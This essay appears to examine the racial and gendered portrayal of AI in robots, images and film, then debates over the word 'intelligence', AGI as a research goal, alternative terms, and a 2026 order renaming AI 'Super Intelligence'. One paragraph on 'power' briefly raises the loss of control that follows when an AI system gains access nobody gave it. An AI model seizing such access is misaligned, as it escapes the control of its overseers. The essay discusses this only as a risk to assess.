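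People seldom gave race as a reason. He, Zhang and Barfield (2026), in *Why That Robot?*, sorted 4,146 explanations from the two experiments and found that 52% were practical and only 1.2% concerned identity or stereotypes. They think the practical reasons often conceal a bias that people don't notice in themselves. Some of those reasons are sound, though, since a brown robot does show less mud. The preference in the hospital is harder to explain this way, because people chose the light robot over the dark one by more than six to one, yet only 6.8% of their reasons concerned cleanliness.

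Other researchers have found little evidence that race affects how people respond to robots. Banks and Koban (2022) concluded in *A Kind Apart* that a humanoid robot's skin tone had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it, and that people mostly judged it as a robot, according to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* The anthropologist Lionel Obadia, who observes people interacting with real robots in Europe and Asia, told the magazine that race has not been a significant factor in those interactions.

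Together, the experiments make it likely that Americans can see race in a skin-coloured robot, and that this sometimes affects their choices. They are much weaker evidence that people see an ordinary white robot as White.

### How Cave and Dihal gathered their evidence

Cave and Dihal look for Whiteness in humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images, and film and television. For robots, they rely mainly on what other scholars have noticed, such as the blue eyes of Kismet, an early social robot. Their best-known example is Sophia, a talking robot with a White woman's face that received Saudi citizenship in 2017. They also quote Laurel Riek and Don Howard, who wrote in 2014 that the vast majority of lifelike robots are "Asian or Caucasian in their features". That supports the complaint that few robots look Black, but it doesn't show that most look White.

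The evidence on voices is mostly anecdotal. One scholar described ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, as performing "standard white middle-class English". In her book on race and technology, Ruha Benjamin describes an Apple employee who asked why the team working on Siri, the company's voice assistant, was not covering African American English. His boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". Benjamin also describes a Black computer scientist who gave his app a White voice to avoid "friction". These stories show that some designers made such choices knowingly, but not how common this was.

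To study stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches on 13 April 2020, using the Tor browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. The top 17 results for "artificial intelligence" mostly showed brains and circuits, but included two White hands and two white robots. The top 18 results for "artificial intelligence robot" nearly all showed figures that were white in colour or racially White. Cave and Dihal argue that the results reflect which images are in circulation, because Google ranks images partly by popularity. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one search engine on one day, in one language.

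White actors played or voiced all the AI characters Cave and Dihal list from film, including the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner*, Ava in *Ex Machina*, HAL in *2001*, and Samantha in *Her*. Cave and Dihal name *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions. They don't say how they chose the films, and there are other exceptions, such as the Oracle in the *Matrix* series, a wise and powerful program played by two Black actresses.

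In 2023 Cave, Dihal and two colleagues examined 142 influential films about AI and found 116 characters who worked on it professionally, only nine of them women. The same method could be used to count the machines by race. The tendency to depict them as white is probably real, since Sparrow describes the main photographic catalogue of humanoid robots as "a wall of white", but nobody can say how strong it is without such a count.

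### Image generators and talking chatbots

Image generators have since made it easier to measure who appears in which role. For *Stable Bias* (2023), Sasha Luccioni and her colleagues used three systems to make about 96,000 pictures of people, most of them at work. When they asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a "CEO" or a "director", 97% of the pictures showed White men. This supports Cave and Dihal's view that pictures of professional authority default to White men, though the study's pictures were of people, not machines.

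Developers can also change the default. Google had tried to make the results from its Gemini model more varied, but in February 2024 it stopped the model from making pictures of people after it generated some Black and Asian soldiers in response to a request for German soldiers of 1943. An image generator's output therefore reflects a company's decisions as well as its training images, and repeating the 2020 test on one would measure both.

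At least one maker of talking chatbots had the film *Her* in mind. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced Samantha in the film, said in May 2024 that OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked her to be the voice of ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI withdrew a voice that many listeners thought was hers, but insisted that another actress had recorded it. This is a single case, but it shows how a film can influence a product. It is impossible to tell whether Altman wanted a White voice or simply Johansson's.

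### Three explanations

Cave and Dihal interpret this evidence through what the sociologist Joe Feagin calls the *white racial frame*, meaning the stereotypes, images and stories that place White people at the top of a racial hierarchy. They offer three explanations for the Whiteness of AI.

The simplest explanation is that White designers make machines in their own image. People who belong to a majority often don't notice that they have a race, so when they try to make a machine look human, they make it look White. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the answer, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, the emperor in the *Flash Gordon* comics of the 1930s, is an East Asian caricature, and critics have seen a West Indian one in Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars*. If White artists can imagine a non-White alien, they could also imagine a non-White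 robot, so making robots White must be a choice.

The example of aliens is clever but proves less than claimed. Aliens are supposed to be foreign, which gives artists a reason not to draw them as White by default. Robots are built in the artist's own society, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Many aliens are also White, including Superman. A White default could therefore still explain most images of robots, with exceptions when a story needs a character to seem foreign.

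Cave and Dihal explain the Whiteness of AI images mainly by arguing that people expect AI to be intelligent, to do professional work and to be powerful, and that the white racial frame assigns these qualities to White people. This would also explain why the machines that conquer humanity in films look White, like Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. They argue that White audiences cannot imagine that beings they regard as inferior would surpass them.

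This explanation is harder to accept as it stands because American stereotypes also portray Asians as intelligent. If AI were portrayed as White because of its intelligence, one might expect far more East Asian machines in Hollywood films. Cave and Dihal could answer that the frame denies Asians other qualities that people expect from AI, such as power, inventiveness and *generality*, the ability to think about anything from no particular point of view. Their argument relies heavily on generality, but they have the least psychological evidence for that quality. The tutoring scene in the study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing it. People preferred a light robot as a tutor, but nearly a quarter of the reasons they gave for that scene were about looking approachable.

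The remaining explanation is the most speculative. People imagine that AI will give them a life of ease, and in America women of colour do much of the domestic and service work that makes such a life possible. A White robot servant would let a White family have this work done without a woman of colour in the home. Cave and Dihal cite Jennifer Rhee, who found that advertisements for household robots show White families at leisure and leave out the women who now do the cleaning. But advertisers also showed White families with washing machines, so the choice of White families is not specific to robots.

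### White plastic and other objections

Quillette's *The White of the AI* attacks the paper for relying on 39 images, 35 of them from Google. It argues that white is the natural colour of plastic, and that a white robot no more suggests race than a white bathtub does. The many white figures in stock images stand out against the blue backgrounds that illustrators like. ISPR's *Humans show racial bias towards robots of different colors* (2018) reports that robot makers have said white suits people's homes. Even Bartneck, who had urged designers to make robots more diverse, said in Scientific American that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine" and warned against sensationalism.

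White plastic explains Nao's appearance well but not Sophia's, since no property of plastic produces a White woman's face. Cave and Dihal say that robots' features become more White as their shape becomes more human. Their case would be stronger if they had separated colour from ethnicity when describing their search results, because so much of what they found was white plastic.

Quillette is less accurate about what the paper contains. It accuses Cave and Dihal of leaving out *Westworld* and the robot Pepper, but they mention both. It correctly says that they leave out Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Japanese engineer who builds androids that look like himself. His robots don't refute their claim, which is limited to the English-speaking West. But the robots do support the explanation that engineers build what looks normal to them, which Cave and Dihal consider insufficient.

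Cave and Dihal openly acknowledge that their method is interpretive, quoting a historian who says that the study of Whiteness relies on evidence "more interpretive than tangible". But their explanations cover almost any picture. A White robot ruler fits because White people hold power in the frame, and a White robot servant fits because the utopia has no people of colour. Black robot servants would fit an old racist stereotype.

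Interpreters also disagree about how a robot's design represents race. Tesla's robot Optimus is mostly white, with a black head and black panels. Some critics saw it as blackface or as the fantasy of a Black servant, while Sparrow sees it as a White robot whose designers added black so that they could defend it.

An experiment could still separate some of these explanations. Researchers could describe the same robot to some people as brilliant and to others as simple but reliable, then ask each group to choose a face for it. If Cave and Dihal are right that people associate intelligence with Whiteness, the brilliant robot should get a White face more often. If White is only the default, the description should make no difference.

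### Shelley Park's reply

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, mostly agrees with Cave and Dihal but thinks they overlooked gender. She says male engineers who build Sophia or program a soothing voice assistant are making ideal daughters, wives and secretaries rather than copies of themselves. She looked again at the 18 robots from the Google search and found that 14 were masculine, with square jaws and broad shoulders. None of them smiled, and several had a hand to the chin like Rodin's *Thinker*. Illustrators imagine AI as a solitary, reasoning man, although companies market it as an attentive female helper.

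This matters for the main explanation because much of what people buy as AI doesn't look like a superior intellect. Park adds that White machines on screen are often childlike, broken or stupid. She doesn't count the Terminator as fully White, and instead sees him as a "dark" savage who threatens White humanity.

She also doubts that more diverse casting would help. A Black actor voices the cyborg Darth Vader, but she doesn't think this makes *Star Wars* any less imperial. Cave and Dihal had complained that a White actor voices Bender, the drinking, gambling robot in *Futurama* who was built in Mexico. She replies that a Mexican actor would be playing the same stereotype.

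In *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal reply that variety among White machines does not amount to racial diversity. They argue that Western culture treats White people as the universal humans, so a White character can be a hero, a genius, a thug or a fool without anyone taking it as a comment on White people, while characters of colour stand for their whole group and get a few stock parts. Their example is *Ex Machina*, in which Ava, played by a White actress, is eloquent and cunning enough to escape. Kyoko, played by an actress of Japanese descent, is a silent servant whom her maker uses for sex. An earlier Black android, Jasmine, appears only briefly and has no head.

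The reply is persuasive about *Ex Machina*, but it changes the claim. The claim in 2020 was that machines are portrayed as White because people think of them as intelligent. By 2021 it was that White machines can be anything, while machines of other races have fewer roles, so a stupid White machine was no objection. This newer claim is easier to test, since someone could compare the range of roles given to machines of each race in a large sample of films. The Oracle would count against it, though a critic might answer that the wise Black adviser is a stock role too.

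Cave and Dihal disagree with Park about the Terminator. They see the Terminator's sculpted muscles as a sign of mind conquering body, which they regard as a White ideal, and they point out that he has to pass as White to carry out his missions. Probably no fact about the film would settle this disagreement.

Sparrow's *Robotics has a race problem* (2020) describes a dilemma for designers. If all robots look White, they suggest that only White people count as fully human. But robots are servants, and a Black robot that obeys orders recalls slavery. Sparrow would prefer designers to avoid giving robots a race. Cave and Dihal reply that human features help people trust a machine, and cite a study of therapy chatbots in which participants, especially Black participants, felt closer to an agent of their own race. They also suggest stories that openly attack the stereotypes, as *Westworld* does,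 and stories that give powerful roles to actors of colour. Their example is *Outside the Wire* (2021), in which Anthony Mackie plays a clever and morally complicated android soldier.

The results of He and colleagues favour Sparrow's view, at least for robots that carry bricks or help in hospitals. Half of the people chose silver or teal when those colours were available. Dihal has since worked on the same problem in illustrations. In 2023 she co-wrote a guide for Better Images of AI, which offers free pictures without white robots or glowing brains.

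### Outside the English-speaking West

*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, collects essays on how people in different parts of the world think about intelligent machines. One chapter describes Japanese engineers who want to build robots with "heart". Another compares AI with the *ogbanje*, a spirit child in Nigerian tradition who dies and is born again. The essays show that a brilliant, solitary intellect is only one way to picture a thinking machine. They are about ideas and stories more than faces, so they can't show how often images of AI in Lagos or Tokyo look White.

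Films are a better place to look for the faces people give AI. In *Enthiran*, a 2010 Tamil blockbuster, a scientist in Chennai builds a robot called Chitti that can learn a whole book at a glance and later turns on its makers with an army of copies. Chitti is as intelligent and powerful as any machine in Hollywood films, and it looks exactly like its Indian maker because Rajinikanth plays both roles.

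Like Ishiguro's androids, Chitti suggests that people give machines the faces they are used to. This is some evidence against the idea that people associate intelligence itself with Whiteness, because India was under British rule for so long, and the British there claimed to have superior minds. If colonial ideas about intelligence determined what AI looks like, they should have affected Chitti's appearance. One film isn't conclusive, and Cave and Dihal never said that the white racial frame governs Tamil cinema. But the comparison suggests that the habit of using familiar faces explains more than they allow.

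White plastic robots are also made in countries where most people are not White. Honda's ASIMO, a Japanese robot that looked like a small astronaut, was mostly white. Obadia thinks that Americans who see race in such machines are applying American racial categories to robots from other countries. Nearly all the experiments so far have used American participants.

### Three possible harms

Cave and Dihal think images of White AI could do harm even if nobody intends it. They worry, for example, that these images lead people to associate intelligence with Whiteness, which could put people of colour off the field and influence whom employers hire. They write only that this "could" happen, but a University of Cambridge press release made the firmer prediction that people of colour would find it harder to get ahead in AI.

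The closest evidence comes from studies of women. In 2009 the psychologist Sapna Cheryan and her colleagues found that women were less interested in computer science when they sat in a room with *Star Trek* posters and video games than in one with nature posters. People can therefore infer from their surroundings who belongs in a field. No one has shown that they draw similar conclusions about race from a picture of a white robot. Quillette objects that the AI field already employs huge numbers of Indian and Chinese researchers. That is true, but it does little to reassure Black students in America.

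Cave and Dihal also fear that users will rank a White machine above people of colour. People already tend to trust automated advice too much, and Cave and Dihal speculate that they will trust it even more when the machine seems White and the person it is judging is not. Bartneck's and Strait's studies give some reason to think that a robot's apparent race affects how people treat it, but neither measured trust in its advice. And most of the systems that judge people have no apparent race, such as those that show an official a fraud score as a number on a screen.

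Cave and Dihal's last worry is that images of AI as White direct public concern towards White middle-class workers, although they expect AI to do more harm to marginalized groups. As with Cave's earlier argument about professional jobs, the evidence for this greater harm is better on automated decisions than on lost work. Even where the public's concern is misplaced, a newspaper may choose a picture of a white robot in a suit because its readers already worry about office jobs. If so, changing the picture would do little to change the worry.

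## Whether to keep, redefine or replace the word

Cave would keep the word "intelligence" and ask people to think about what they are doing when they use it. One reason is that nobody can replace a word that millions of people use, though an editor can easily replace a picture of a white robot.

A new word can also take on the attitudes attached to the old one. Goddard's technical term "moron" soon became an insult. So did "mentally retarded", which doctors and psychologists later preferred. If people look down on those who score badly on a test, renaming what the test measures probably won't stop them.

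Cave's remedy depends on speakers examining themselves, but nobody has shown that this changes what they do. An engineer could read about Galton and go on ranking models exactly as before.

### Who gets to choose the definition

*Unsocial Intelligence* accepts that any definition of AGI will depend on somebody's values, and proposes that many more people should have a say in choosing those values. Its best argument is that this would be fairer, because companies say AGI will transform everyone's life, but the people who define it are mostly technical experts with a good deal of power over what gets built.

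Publishing the reasons for a definition would not be enough, as *Unsocial Intelligence* shows with an example from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks governments to review its summaries for policymakers, and 89% of the reviews come from developed countries. The philosopher Ahmad Elabbar argues that openness about the value choices in these reports does little to help most people. Someone who knows nothing about carbon accounting can't work out which other way of counting emissions would better suit her values.

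A citizens' assembly, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue, could give the public a say in how AGI is defined without a referendum on every technical question. Ireland has used one to debate climate change. An assembly could reasonably decide whether a definition of AGI should count unpaid care for a sick parent, but it would still need testers to find out whether a particular machine can provide that care.

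Assemblies are slow, though, and models change every few months. Assemblies in different countries might also choose different definitions, which would make it harder to compare systems or write international rules. *Unsocial Intelligence* acknowledges a similar drawback, that definitions tying intelligence to its social setting may be harder to measure.

### Giving up AGI as the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think better definitions of AGI would not be enough. They want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal", because they think talk of AGI worsens six existing problems, which they call traps.

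- **Illusion of Consensus.** People use the same term and assume they want the same thing. Two laboratories may both be pursuing AGI when one wants a machine that learns quickly and the other wants one that does paid work.
- **Supercharging Bad Science.** Vague aims lead to claims that no experiment could refute. Researchers have described a model that links objects to their visual context as showing "imagination", without checking whether this resembles what people do when they imagine.
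- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Researchers present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one.
- **Goal Lottery.** Luck or money decides which goals people adopt. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks, for example, because high scores bring funding and prestige, even when they say little about how a model works in practice.
- **Generality Debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder later.
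- **Normalized Exclusion.** The people and academic disciplines that AI affects have no part in setting its goals. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that few patients or teachers would have chosen.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once instead of AGI, and having a wider group of people choose them. For example, a team might aim to detect a certain cancer earlier, and everyone could then see whether it had succeeded.

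They also consider whether researchers could keep AGI as a goal but define it more carefully, as *Levels of AGI* tried to do. They concede that they can't rule this out, but they think the word carries so much cultural significance that even a careful definition will encourage hype. They also think that having a single goal for the whole field conflicts with pursuing many different ones.

The argument is strong as advice to someone designing an experiment, but less convincing about the field as a whole, because most of the traps would remain if researchers stopped using the word "AGI". They would still chase benchmark scores, for example. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field must have one overarching goal, but that phrase is at least as vague as "AGI" and could easily create its own illusion of consensus.

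A goal that nobody can define may still be productive. OpenAI has pursued AGI since its early years, and in 2026 its models solved famous problems in mathematics and computer science. This counts against the idea that such a vague goal must lead to poor research. It doesn't show that OpenAI needed the goal, since a company aiming only at mathematics might have done as well. If academics stopped talking about AGI while companies kept trying to build it, governments would still need a name for what they were regulating.

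### Five words for one model

Several writers have proposed replacements for "intelligent". A useful way to test them is to apply each one to a hypothetical model that proves theorems that have defeated professional mathematicians, but often miscounts the chairs in a photograph. The middle column is an informed guess, because nobody seems to have surveyed readers.

| Word | What a reader would probably expect | How well it fits this model |
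|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | It can do easy mental tasks as well as hard ones | Badly |
| High-achieving | It has mastered mathematics that people already know | Partly, since it also proves new theorems |
| Capable | It is good at whatever the speaker has in mind | Well, if the speaker names the task |
| General | It is good at nearly everything | Badly |
| Powerful | It can make things happen in the world | Nobody can tell without knowing what it controls |

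Calling an AI system "intelligent" misleads readers because they expect its abilities to go together as they do in people. A person who can prove a new theorem, for example, can nearly always count chairs.

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose reserving the word "intelligence" for a system's maximal capacity to achieve *novel* goals. On this definition, a pupil shows intelligence when she solves a kind of puzzle she has never seen, but achievement if she has already practised a hundred similar ones. They concluded from the evidence available in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence.

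The distinction between achievement and intelligence is useful because it prevents a developer from passing off memorized answers as reasoning. But it no longer supports a general verdict against AI. The imaginary model that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have memorized the proof, so by this definition it is intelligent at mathematics. The distinction is hard to apply to ordinary benchmark questions, because the same correct answer could show achievement in one model and intelligence in another, and outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

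Their definition also concerns the best a system can do, which may differ from what it usually does. They report that in people, intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much intellectual activity someone typically engages in. A hospital choosing software to read scans would want to know how well it usually performs.

"Capable" has the advantage of prompting people to ask "of what?" Calling the model capable of proving theorems gives nobody a reason to trust it with photographs. But people often leave out the task and speak of "more capable models", as Kaplan and OpenAI's leaders do when they discuss limits on AI. Without a named task, "capable" is as much a matter of degree as "intelligent", and it hides the fact that somebody chose the tasks on which the comparison depends. It does seem to carry less of the old claim to authority, since few people think that being the most capable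 person in a trade qualifies someone to govern.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue for "generality". They say evaluators can measure how well a model does across many tasks without assuming that a hidden quality called intelligence exists, or that some fixed set of tasks reveals it. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for only the first two games, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind the three games and can't find one that suits them all. A third aims for good average performance across the games and needs neither assumption.

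But somebody chose those three games. Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected score over a "task environment", which gives each task a probability. The choice of probabilities can change the result, as the weights can in Legg and Hutter's formula. The imaginary model would score much better if most of the tasks were mathematical. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators to use a "diverse and representative" sample, which leaves open what it should represent.

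They recognize that an average can hide where a model fails, and propose a second measure based on how the model's success varies with difficulty. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 2. Model A solves every task above 1 and none below, a bit like the mathematician that can't count chairs, and Model B does the reverse.

1. Both solve half the tasks, so their averages are equal.
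2. The proposed measure is 1 divided by the spread of the solved tasks around their own mean difficulty.
3. A's solved tasks lie between 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, and B's between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The spread is the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29, in both cases.
4. Both models therefore score about 3.5.

The formula gives the same result for the two kinds of model it was supposed to distinguish. Worse, a model that solved every task from 0 to 2 would have a spread of about 0.82 and score only 1.2. A graph of success against difficulty would separate all three models, so Dhar and colleagues are right that evaluators should look at the whole curve. Evaluators would still have to decide whether to plot difficulty for people or for the model, because counting chairs is easy for people and apparently hard for this model.

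Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that researchers use "generality" in at least eight senses, including a variety of tasks, a variety of data, and success on tasks that were missing from the training data.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to talk about capability and power instead of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, which people have increased mainly through better tools and knowledge rather than better brains. They want AI policy to focus on how much power people let systems have.

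"Power" is the most useful substitute for "intelligence" when discussing loss of control. An AI model that is strong at mathematics might be harmless on an isolated computer, while a much weaker one with access to a power station could do serious damage. But before a company connects a model to anything, it has to predict what the model would do with the access. "Power" therefore can't replace an account of the model's abilities, including its ability to gain access that nobody gave it.

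### Respect, initiative and kinship

All of these substitutes cover only abilities that an examiner could score, but other traditions include more. In 2001 Elena Grigorenko and her colleagues published a study of how Luo people in a Kenyan village talk about clever children. They found four main terms: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle practical problems) and *paro* (initiative). Only *rieko* correlated with scores on Western-style tests.

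In a related study, Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested 85 Kenyan children on their knowledge of herbal medicines. The children who knew the most tended to score worse on vocabulary tests, perhaps because families who expected a child to stay in the village taught them about the plants and put less weight on school.

As descriptions, the Luo terms don't conflict with psychologists' concept of intelligence. If a psychologist says that a rude boy with high test scores is intelligent, and his grandmother says that he lacks *luoro*, they can both be right. But the two views do conflict if a village has money to send one child to secondary school and must decide what to reward.

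AI developers usually separate what a model can do from whether it behaves considerately. A developer guided by the Luo terms would consider a brilliant but inconsiderate system only a partial success, and might change what it trains the system to do. Bostrom's worry would remain, because it doesn't depend on what anyone calls intelligent.

Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme, makes a more direct challenge. Its leaders, Jason Edward Lewis and Hēmi Whaanga, want to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems, which they think give more weight to relationships with family, land and other living things than the industry's idea of a solitary reasoner does. There are hundreds of Indigenous peoples, and they don't share one theory of the mind, so the programme works through separate local groups. Its ideas are best understood as rival proposals for what to build. Anthropologists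 can describe these ideas accurately, but the programme has to build machines based on them to show that such machines would work well.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Academics were looking for a more modest word when President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, by Stanciuc (2026), reports that he had complained to the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

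He had also held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order cites no other consultation. The poll drew more people than any citizens' assembly could hold, but it offered only two options, both flattering, and no debate.

The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" (SI) changed the name but not what it refers to. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spam filter, for example, seems to qualify. The order also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days.

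Trump's order renaming AI to "Super Intelligence" replaces a word that describes how something came to exist with one that praises it, which makes the term more evaluative and less informative. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the change as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The White House gave a different reason, that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. That is true of the best models, but it doesn't justify renaming simpler AI systems such as spam filters.

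The results of the episode are mixed so far, though Cave might take it as evidence that replacing a word is quixotic. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that officials had mostly complied by early December. The old term survived in places, including half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". An order can apparently change what the issuer's employees write within a couple of months, but it has much less effect on other people.

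The new name also makes an existing debate harder to follow. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, while the administration promotes Super Intelligence in a competition for children. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. If he is right, "SI" will have a different meaning in a federal agency's report than in the law Congress writes after reading it.
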